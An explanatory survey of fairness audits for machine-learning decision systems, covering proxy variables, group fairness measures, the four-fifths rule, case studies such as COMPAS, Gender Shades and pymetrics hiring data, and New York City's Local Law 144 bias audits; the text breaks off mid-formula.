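# Finding Hidden Unfairness in Machine-Learning Models: Fairness Audits, Adversarial Tests and Sensitivity Analysis

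## What hidden unfairness is and what an audit examines

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past examples and applies to new cases. Banks use such models to decide on loans, employers use them to sort applications, and some courts use them to estimate the chance that a defendant will offend again. These models can treat people unequally by race, sex, age or some other protected attribute (a characteristic on which unequal treatment is usually forbidden or suspect). The unfairness is hidden when neither the list of inputs nor the average accuracy reveals it. A fairness audit is a structured examination of whether a model, or the system around it, treats groups or similar individuals unequally.

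Auditors ask three easily confused questions: whether outcomes differ between groups, whether the model depends on group membership or a stand-in for it, and whether that dependence is unjustified. Data on past decisions can show that outcomes differ, but showing dependence usually takes an experiment or a look inside the model. Whether the dependence is unjustified is partly a moral or legal judgement that can't be settled by statistics alone. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, treats every statistical criterion as a diagnostic. No criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and passing a test does not prove that a system is fair.

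### How a model can disadvantage a group without knowing the group

Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), explains that deleting the protected attribute from the data, an approach called "fairness through unawareness", fails because other inputs carry the same information. These inputs are called proxies. For example, postcode is a proxy for race wherever neighbourhoods are segregated. Even when no single input is a strong proxy, the remaining columns in a rich enough dataset can jointly reconstruct the deleted attribute.

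Biased labels can also make a model unfair. A model learns to reproduce the outcomes recorded in its training examples, and those outcomes are often people's opinions. Essay-grading software, for example, learns from human graders, whose marks may be discriminatory. A ranking system that learns from evaluators' comparisons of candidates will, as Ferrara puts it, conflate prejudice with merit if it treats those comparisons as accurate measurements of quality.

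Unrepresentative data can also make a model unfair, even when nobody has judged anyone unfairly, because the model has too few examples of some people. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a 2016 study of langid.py, a widely used tool that identifies the language of a text. The tool classified 13.2% of tweets in African-American English as not English, compared with 7.6% of tweets in English closer to white speakers' usage. The tool has no input for race, and the likely cause is that African-American English was under-represented in the training text. Such a problem would barely affect overall accuracy, since a small group contributes few cases to the average.

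Averages can also hide unfairness when opposing effects cancel out. Suppose a hiring model marks applicants down for career breaks, which more women have, and marks them up for a certificate that more women hold. The two effects could balance so that men and women get the same share of interviews, but a woman with a career break and no certificate would still be at a disadvantage. Ferrara gives this cancellation as the reason equal overall outcomes can hide unequal treatment.

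### What an auditor can inspect, and with what access

An auditor may examine the training data (who is in it, who is missing, who supplied the labels) and the target, meaning the quantity the model predicts. The target needs scrutiny because it is often a substitute for what the decision maker cares about. An employer who wants good work, for example, may have only managers' ratings. The auditor may also examine the outputs, the errors, and what staff do with the model's advice. Systems described as automated rarely run without human judgement, and a decision is often made up of several smaller ones. A sociologist who studied hiring at elite American consulting, banking and law firms counted about nine stages, from outreach to the events where firms try to win over the candidates they have chosen. An audit of the CV-scoring model alone would cover only one part of that process.

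Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, take over an existing division of this work into data audits, model audits and ecosystem audits, the last covering the whole organisation and its social setting. Outsiders can rarely do an ecosystem audit, because it needs broad access. Access to the model itself comes in grades:

- Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs, without inspecting code, parameters or training data.
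- White-box access opens the whole model, including its internal weights and the ability to train it further.
- Grey-box access lies in between and exposes some of the inner workings.
- Outside-the-box access covers documents about the model, such as its methodology and the developer's internal evaluations.

The term "grey-box access" can mean different things. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a framework for investigating AI incidents, the grey-box investigator has usage logs, prompts and configuration files but nothing from inside the model, typically because the company running the model bought it from someone else. An audit report that claims grey-box access should therefore list what the auditors had. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often work with black-box interaction, while internal teams may have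 full access.

A fairness audit can gain more from extra queries or computing power than from access to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with group gaps of varying size. They then trained a second network to estimate each classifier's gap from its outputs on 4 to 100 queries. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the estimating network was reasonably large. Enlarging that network cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a group gap is the difference between two averages of outputs, which an auditor can already see without internal access.

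The result reversed when Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer, who answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no predictions could not tell honest answers from false ones better than chance, no matter how many queries they made or how large a network they used. Each classifier had only five inputs, so the exact figures will not carry over to a commercial system. But even there, black-box access is probably adequate for measuring a gap only when the auditor can trust the answers.

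Many auditors cannot query the model and must work from whatever data the organisation gives them. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage, using three kinds of data: aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them. Although estimating differences between groups is one of the simplest tasks in the field, stripping down or anonymising the individual records to protect privacy could greatly increase the error and make the assessment unreliable. An organisation can therefore appear cooperative while providing data that no longer shows its disparities.

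### Measures of unequal treatment

Write $A$ for the group, $\hat{Y}$ for the decision (1 if favourable), $Y$ for what actually happens (1 if, say, the borrower would repay) and $R$ for the score behind the decision. The simplest measures need only $A$ and $\hat{Y}$. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision:

$$s_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a).$$

The selection-rate gap between two groups is $s_1 - s_2$. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, $s_a / \max_b s_b$. When every group has the same selection rate, the decision is statistically independent of the group. This condition is called demographic parity, statistical parity or independence.

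Under the four-fifths rule in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged members of the group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive made the pool of applicants untypical. Under the "bottom line" provision, agencies usually do not examine the components of a selection process that shows no adverse impact overall, so a component that disadvantages a group can go unexamined if another component offsets its effect.

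Ferrara objects to any fixed cut-off that ignores sample size. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women get a job, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.6, but chance could easily explain the gap. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women get a job, the ratio is 0.84, which would pass a cut-off of 0.8 even though chance could not explain the gap.

The rule's legal basis is also in doubt. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing law on adverse impact applies to hiring tools that use AI. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion of 9 June, holds the guidelines that contain the rule unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. The opinion acknowledges that the guidelines are still in effect.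 Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected final action on the interpretive parts for November 2026, but no final rule had appeared at the time of its report. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) concludes that none of this excuses employers from monitoring their selection tools. The impact ratio means the same thing as a statistic whatever happens to the rule, and auditors use the 0.8 threshold well outside employment.

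Once the true outcome $Y$ is available, an auditor can compare mistakes. The false negative rate is the share of deserving people whom the model turns down, and the false positive rate is the share of undeserving people whom it accepts:

$$\text{FNR}_a = P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, A=a), \qquad \text{FPR}_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a).$$

An error-rate gap is the difference in either rate between two groups. When both gaps are zero the model satisfies equalized odds, or separation. Calibration looks at the same data from the other end and asks whether a score means the same thing for everyone:

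$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=b) \quad \text{for every score } r.$$

Sufficiency requires that people with the same score $r$ repay at the same rate in each group. Strict calibration also requires that rate to equal $r$, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay.

In general, these measures cannot all be equal across groups. Kleinberg and colleagues and, independently, Chouldechova proved that when groups differ in their base rate, the share of members for whom $Y=1$, no model can satisfy both separation and sufficiency, except in highly restrictive cases. Ferrara traces both proofs to the dispute over COMPAS, a score of reoffending risk. Suppose a lender approves 80% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups, so that the error rates match and separation holds. If half of one group would repay, then 40% of its members are good approvals and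 10% are bad ones, so 80% of its approved borrowers repay. If only a fifth of the other group would repay, good and bad approvals each make up 16% of its members, so only half of its approved borrowers repay. Sufficiency therefore fails, and the selection rates also differ, at 50% and 32%. An auditor who reports that a model "fails" one of these measures therefore has to explain why that measure is the one that matters in that case.

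Group measures are silent about particular people. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for a person with features $x$, the usual formula is

$$D\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \le d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ measures how different two people are and $D$ how different their outcomes are. Everything hangs on $d$, and choosing a $d$ that captures the relevant ethical intuitions is, as Ferrara concedes, inherently difficult. Counterfactual fairness, a definition due to Kusner and colleagues, asks instead whether the same person would have got the same decision had they belonged to another group:

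$$\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = \hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U),$$

where $U$ stands for the person's background characteristics and the arrow for setting the group to a given value. This is a stronger demand than it looks. Setting the group also changes everything that group membership causes, such as where someone grew up, so the auditor needs a causal diagram of how the variables influence one another. Editing one field in a database is not the same operation.

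### A loan model that never receives the group

A small invented example illustrates these differences. Two groups of equal size apply for loans. In each group, 50% are high earners. In group 1, 80% live in postcode A, and in group 2, 20% do. Where people live is independent of what they earn. The model's only inputs are income and postcode, so it does not receive the applicant's group. It approves high earners in postcode A and refuses everyone else.

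Group 1's approval rate is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and Group 2's is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The selection-rate gap is 30 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.25, far below the four-fifths threshold. Yet changing the group on an applicant's record never changes the decision, so there are no discriminatory pairs (two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute and get different decisions).

To work out errors, suppose further that all high earners would repay and nobody else would.

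| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40% | 10% |
| Approved, among residents of postcode A | 50% | 50% |
| Refused, among those who would repay | 20% | 80% |
| Approved, among those who would not repay | 0% | 0% |
| Repaid, among those approved | 100% | 100% |
| Would have repaid, among those refused | 17% | 44% |

This model harms the creditworthy applicants it refuses, four in five of whom are in group 2. A lender could still defend it, because the gap between the groups disappears when applicants are compared within the same postcode, and every borrower in both groups repays. The harm is hard to detect because a bank ordinarily has no repayment record for someone it turned away. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decisions being audited determine which outcomes can be observed. Approving a random sample of applicants regardless of score would supply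 the missing records, but such experiments raise ethical objections, and *Testing discrimination in practice* describes them as rare.

Whether the model is counterfactually fair depends on why the groups live apart. If group membership influences where people live, for example through past segregation, then some members of group 2 would have lived in postcode A had they belonged to group 1, and the high earners among them would have got the loan, so the model fails. If the association has no such cause, the model passes. Under the supposition about repayment, using the postcode does not benefit the lender, because approving all high earners would bring both groups to a 50% approval rate with no bad loans. If residents of postcode A really had been safer borrowers, it would be debatable whether using the postcode was justified.

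### The methods and the evidence they yield

Each of the main audit methods gives a different answer on this model.

- An auditor who compares recorded outcomes takes a file of past decisions and computes the measures above for each group. Here the 30-point gap appears at once, with no indication of where it comes from.
- In a paired test the model receives two inputs alike in everything except a signal of a protected attribute, such as the name on a CV. Changing the loan applicant's recorded group has no effect, while moving a high earner from postcode A to another postcode turns approval into refusal.
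- Adversarial testing here means an automated search for inputs on which a model discriminates, usually in the form of discriminatory pairs. It would go through every possible loan applicant and return nothing.
- Input sensitivity analysis measures how much the outputs, or the gap between groups, change when an input varies. Set every applicant's postcode to A and both groups reach 50% approval, which locates the whole gap in that one input.
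- Feature-importance scores state how much each input contributed to the output; SHAP, a widely used family of them, derives its scores from the Shapley value in game theory. A ranking for the loan model would list income and postcode, with no row for the group.
- Assumption sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an audit's assumptions would have to be before its conclusion changed. If the auditor had guessed each applicant's group from a surname, for instance, it would give the rate of wrong guesses that could account for the 30 points.

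The studies behind these methods also rest on different kinds of evidence. Records of real decisions are well suited to showing that outcomes differ, but they can easily mislead about the causes. An analysis of parole hearings found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero as a food break approached, and readers took this as proof that hungry judges are harsh. A later investigation found that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed far less often, came last in each session.

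Experiments remove that kind of confusion because the researcher decides what differs between two cases, but they answer a narrower question. *Testing discrimination in practice* argues that most field experiments with matched applicants test blindness, meaning whether the decision maker uses the protected attribute directly. These experiments hold even simple proxies such as neighbourhood constant, so they probably understate how much irrelevant characteristics affect real decisions. The loan model is an extreme example. Simulations, such as those of Goyal and colleagues, are experiments on artificial models. They can show how well an audit method performs, because the experimenter knows the true answer, but they can't show how much unfairness exists in the world.

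A proof applies to every model that meets its premises. For example, separation and sufficiency have been proved incompatible, so no amount of engineering can make such a model satisfy both, but the proof doesn't show whether any particular lender discriminates. Case reports from journalists, employees or rejected applicants are at the other extreme, because a well-documented report can establish that something happened at least once but not how often. For a long time, the public evidence on CV-screening software was mostly a few accounts from employers and job-seekers.

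## Comparing outcomes across groups in records of real decisions

Comparing recorded outcomes between groups is the simplest kind of audit, and it needs no access to the model. Employers, courts and hospitals often already keep records of past decisions, so the audit can be cheap. Its results describe what happened in practice, but the auditor cannot control who applied, how the applicants differed or which records are missing.

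### How the comparison works

The auditor has to define what counts as a decision. In hiring, it could be a recommendation, an interview or an offer, and a gap between groups at one stage can shrink or grow at the next. The auditor also needs to know each person's group, which may be self-reported, taken from an official's records or guessed.

Any two groups will differ a little by chance. For selection rates $s_1$ and $s_2$ in groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, a standard check is the two-proportion z-test:

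$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{s_1 n_1 + s_2 n_2}{n_1+n_2}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and the denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups' true rate were $\hat p$. If the true rates were equal, $z$ would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. In Ferrara's two hiring examples, $z$ is 0.9 for the groups of 10 and about 11 for the groups of 10,000.

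A small gap can produce a high $z$ when the groups are large. Selection rates of 50% and 49% in groups of 100,000 give a $z$ of 4.5, but the impact ratio is 0.98. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule therefore usually looks for both a low impact ratio and a high $z$.

### Early studies of faces, defendants and patients

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru had no records of past decisions, so they built a test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The products' overall error rates were 6% to 12%, but the rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

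The European portraits tended to be sharper, which might have explained the difference, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa's parliament, whose photographs were of similar quality to the European ones. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. Because the researchers chose the faces, these figures don't measure how often the products made errors for customers.

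Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018. By then, the three companies had released new versions with much lower error rates, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Microsoft's gap between its best-served and worst-served subgroups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, still had error rates as high as 31% on darker-skinned women. The re-test shows that the improvement was possible, though it does not prove that the audit caused it.

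The dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score, began with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to court and jail records. They limited the analysis to people scored before trial and treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending, which they defined as a new arrest within two years. A false positive harms the defendant, who is labeled higher risk but is not arrested again.

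| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica interpreted the unequal error rates as evidence of racial bias. The vendor, Northpointe, rejected that conclusion. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the name of Northpointe's parent brand, equivant, defends the scores as satisfying "accuracy equity and predictive parity". Predictive parity means that people with the same label reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. The 63% and 59% in the table are fairly close to meeting that standard.

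A short formula connects the two sides' figures. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of its higher-risk defendants who do. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The score correctly flags a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. Multiplying this by $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ gives the share of the group that it flags wrongly, and dividing by $1-p$ expresses those false alarms as a share of the people who did not reoffend. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups, equal to its overall 61% and 37%, the false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. About three quarters of the gap that ProPublica reported would therefore remain, only because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

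This arithmetic explains the gap but doesn't justify it, because the extra false alarms still fall on Black defendants and recorded arrests may not track crime equally well in both groups. The data also had errors. ProPublica checked 400 random cases and found that it had matched 3.75% of them to the wrong records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important error in the two-year reoffending datasets, which a growing number of fairness researchers were using.

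Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra help. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The disparity arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of care. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally sick White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

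According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the manufacturer confirmed the bias using records of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which cut the bias by more than 80% on one measure. An auditor who had checked the predictions only against recorded costs could easily have missed the bias.

### The pymetrics hiring models

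Hiring algorithms were harder to study because vendors rarely share their records. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to tell the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5. The other applications, about 42%, are unlikely to get any further, because an average position draws 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. The games include no questions about race, and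 pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds.

With all positions pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in a 2023 analysis that also pooled all the applications. Bommasani and colleagues object that US guidelines apply the rule job by job to find out whether a particular employer discriminates, which a figure pooled over 156 employers cannot show.

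An invented example with two positions shows how much pooling can hide.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.5 |
| Position 2 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The pooled success rates are identical, although Black applicants for position 2 are half as likely to succeed as White applicants. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance ($z$ = 3.1). Position 1 also fails the four-fifths rule, because White applicants succeed at only 0.67 times the rate of Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. The average across jobs would hide that the tool was steering people into different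 kinds of work.

Pooling positions can also produce a gap between groups that exists in no single position. Suppose an employer accepts 60% of applicants from each group for one position and 20% for another. If 150 of 200 White applicants apply for the first position and 150 of 200 Black applicants apply for the second, with the rest applying for the other position, the pooled acceptance rates are 50% for White applicants and 30% for Black applicants.

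Testing each position separately can produce false alarms. Out of 1,000 fair positions, about 25 would show a $z$ above 1.96 against a given group by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit these false alarms. It ranks the $m$ tests from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if only chance were at work). It finds the last rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/m$, and accepts the results up to that rank. On average, at most 5% of the accepted results should then be false alarms.

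The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact when the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
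| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, or 25.87% of their total, to the 82 positions with adverse impact on them, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would have succeeded. That is about 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants, which is more than the pooled gap of 5.8 percentage points between Black and White applicants. The disadvantage is therefore concentrated in a minority of positions, and the other positions dilute it in the pooled figure. Reversals like position 1 in the example seem rare, since only 4 positions showed adverse impact on White applicants after correction.

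Even grouping the positions into broad occupations hid most of the adverse impact. The average impact ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and very few positions in that field had enough data to test. Few positions had adverse impact by sex alone, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

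Race is missing for almost 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask about it. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess it. They expect their totals to understate the harm because they could not count affected applicants who did not report their race, or include positions with too few reports. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentages are less certain, because the measured ratio for a position could be too high or too low if people who report their race score differently from people who do not, and the difference varies by group.

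An earlier outside audit, which pymetrics funded, was more favourable. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the external researchers inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true, because the later records involve 555 models and a constraint that works on the training data may not work on the people who actually apply. Checking how a company builds its models is useful, but it can't replace examining the decisions that follow.

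The records cover the same people's applications to different employers, so they also show a harm that comparisons between groups would miss: some people are rejected everywhere they apply. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any. For any given number of applications, rejection from every position was more common than it would have been if the decisions had been independent. One reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so a poor performance also affects their applications to other jobs during that time.

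The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that screened for plausibly similar jobs. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

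Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where total rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters made the invented applicants about equally appealing, whereas some real applicants are less suitable and would be rejected repeatedly by any sensible set of employers. The pymetrics records contain no independent measure of suitability, so researchers can't use them to separate the effect of suitability from the effect of sharing a vendor.

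### Why a gap is not proof, and why equality is no defence

Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that the treatment of Black applicants for the 82 positions was unlawful. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but we cannot tell from the records how well the games predict performance at work, or whether another procedure would have served the employer as well with a smaller gap. A difference in selection rates could come from a difference in relevant skills, from a game that is irrelevant to the job but that one group plays differently, or from both.

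Auditors often try to compare similar people, usually with a regression, which estimates how the decision varies with one characteristic while holding others fixed. When ProPublica did this for COMPAS, adjusting for earlier offences, age, sex and later reoffending, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score. However, the regression divided age into only three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. If scores fall with age inside a band, and Black defendants in that band are younger on average, some of the effect of age will look like an effect of race.

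Adding more controls does not solve the problem, because the auditor has to decide which ones are legitimate. *Testing discrimination in practice* discusses a pay gap between men and women that disappears once the analyst controls for performance reviews. This could mean that the employer pays fairly or that the reviews are biased. Similarly, controlling for postcode in the loan model from the previous section hides the input that caused the gap.

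Equal selection rates can be just as misleading. Suppose an employer gets 100 applications from each of two groups, and 40 people in each group are qualified. It interviews all 40 qualified people in group 1 and 40 people picked at random from group 2. Both selection rates are 40%, so the impact ratio is 1. But on average, only 16 of the people picked from group 2 will be qualified, and 24 qualified people in that group won't get an interview. An auditor would need information about qualifications to notice the problem.

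### Outcome tests

An auditor who knows how the selected people turned out can use an outcome test, which compares their success rates between groups. The test needs no data on qualifications and avoids arguments over which applicants are comparable. The reasoning is that if a bank demands more of women than of men, the women who get loans should default less often. The test also avoids the selective labels problem, because it uses only people whose outcomes the bank can see. The pymetrics records do not allow such a test because they do not show how the people hired performed.

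This reasoning is wrong. Whether a bank applies the same standard to each group depends on how it treats people near the cut-off, but the default rate is an average over everyone it approves, including people far from it. *Testing discrimination in practice* calls this problem infra-marginality.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 20%. Among the women it approves, 80 have a risk of 5% and 20 have a risk of 15%. Among the men, 50 have a risk of 7% and 50 have a risk of 15%. The expected default rates are 7% for women and 11% for men. An outcome test would suggest that the bank is stricter with women, even though it applies the same limit to everyone.

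Now suppose the bank lowers the limit to 10% for men only. It refuses the 50 men with a risk of 15%, while still lending to women with the same risk. The remaining men default at 7%, the same rate as the women. The outcome test now shows no difference, even though the bank has started to discriminate against men.

In the COMPAS data, Black defendants with a higher-risk label were arrested again slightly more often than White defendants with that label, 63% against 59%. This difference could mean that the score was lenient towards Black defendants, which is the conclusion a naive outcome test would give. But the higher-risk label covers every score from 5 to 10, so the difference could also arise because a larger share of the Black defendants with that label were near the top of the range.

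An auditor who has the scores can avoid much of the difficulty by comparing people with nearly the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, compared the health of Black and White patients with similar predicted risk. A bank can usually do this with its own loans, but an outsider often sees only who was approved.

The threshold test is meant to help an outsider estimate the cut-off that the decision maker applied to each group. It uses whatever characteristics of the applicants are available, together with the outcomes of those approved. Unlike the ordinary outcome test, it needs a statistical model of how characteristics, groups and outcomes are related. If that model is wrong, the estimated cut-offs may be wrong too.

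## Audits required by law and audits of public systems

Most employers never show outsiders their hiring records, so some lawmakers have tried to make employers publish their own comparisons between groups. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision-making software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Audits of public systems have mostly come about through records requests and political pressure instead.

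### New York City's Local Law 144

An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in New York City must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and set out the required calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

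If the tool decides who moves forward, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median $m$ of all applicants:

$$r_a = P(R > m \mid A=a).$$

The impact ratio then compares scoring rates. The auditor reports these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that the auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must state how many people the figures omit because their group is unknown. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

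The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for the required documents as a job-seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer in late 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. An employer with no report may have broken the law, but it also may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may have put the report where the students could not find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply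 but not the ones that fail to. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's December 2025 findings. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. DCWP agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026)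 also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### What the published ratios can reveal

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had found only 9 ratios below 0.8 among 386. The two results differ less than they appear to, because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count towards the 53%. The later collection is also much larger.

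Both collections probably make the market look fairer than it is. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditing firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit can be sensible for an employer, since the largest fine is $1,500 per violation per day and a published low ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

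Even an honest and complete audit can miss a large disparity, because the median is rarely the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

The choice of data can matter as much as the formula. Employers may rely on results pooled from other employers and other kinds of job, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The pymetrics records showed how much this pooling can hide. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, that seemed to describe the same vendor's tools. The rules also allow "test data" when there are too few real records. About 16% of the reports used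 it, and in one of them the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so that audit did not measure the tool.

Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that each group could have. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom $k$ succeeded, and there are $x$ applicants of unknown group, then

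$$\frac{k}{n+x} \le s_a \le \frac{k+x}{n+x}.$$

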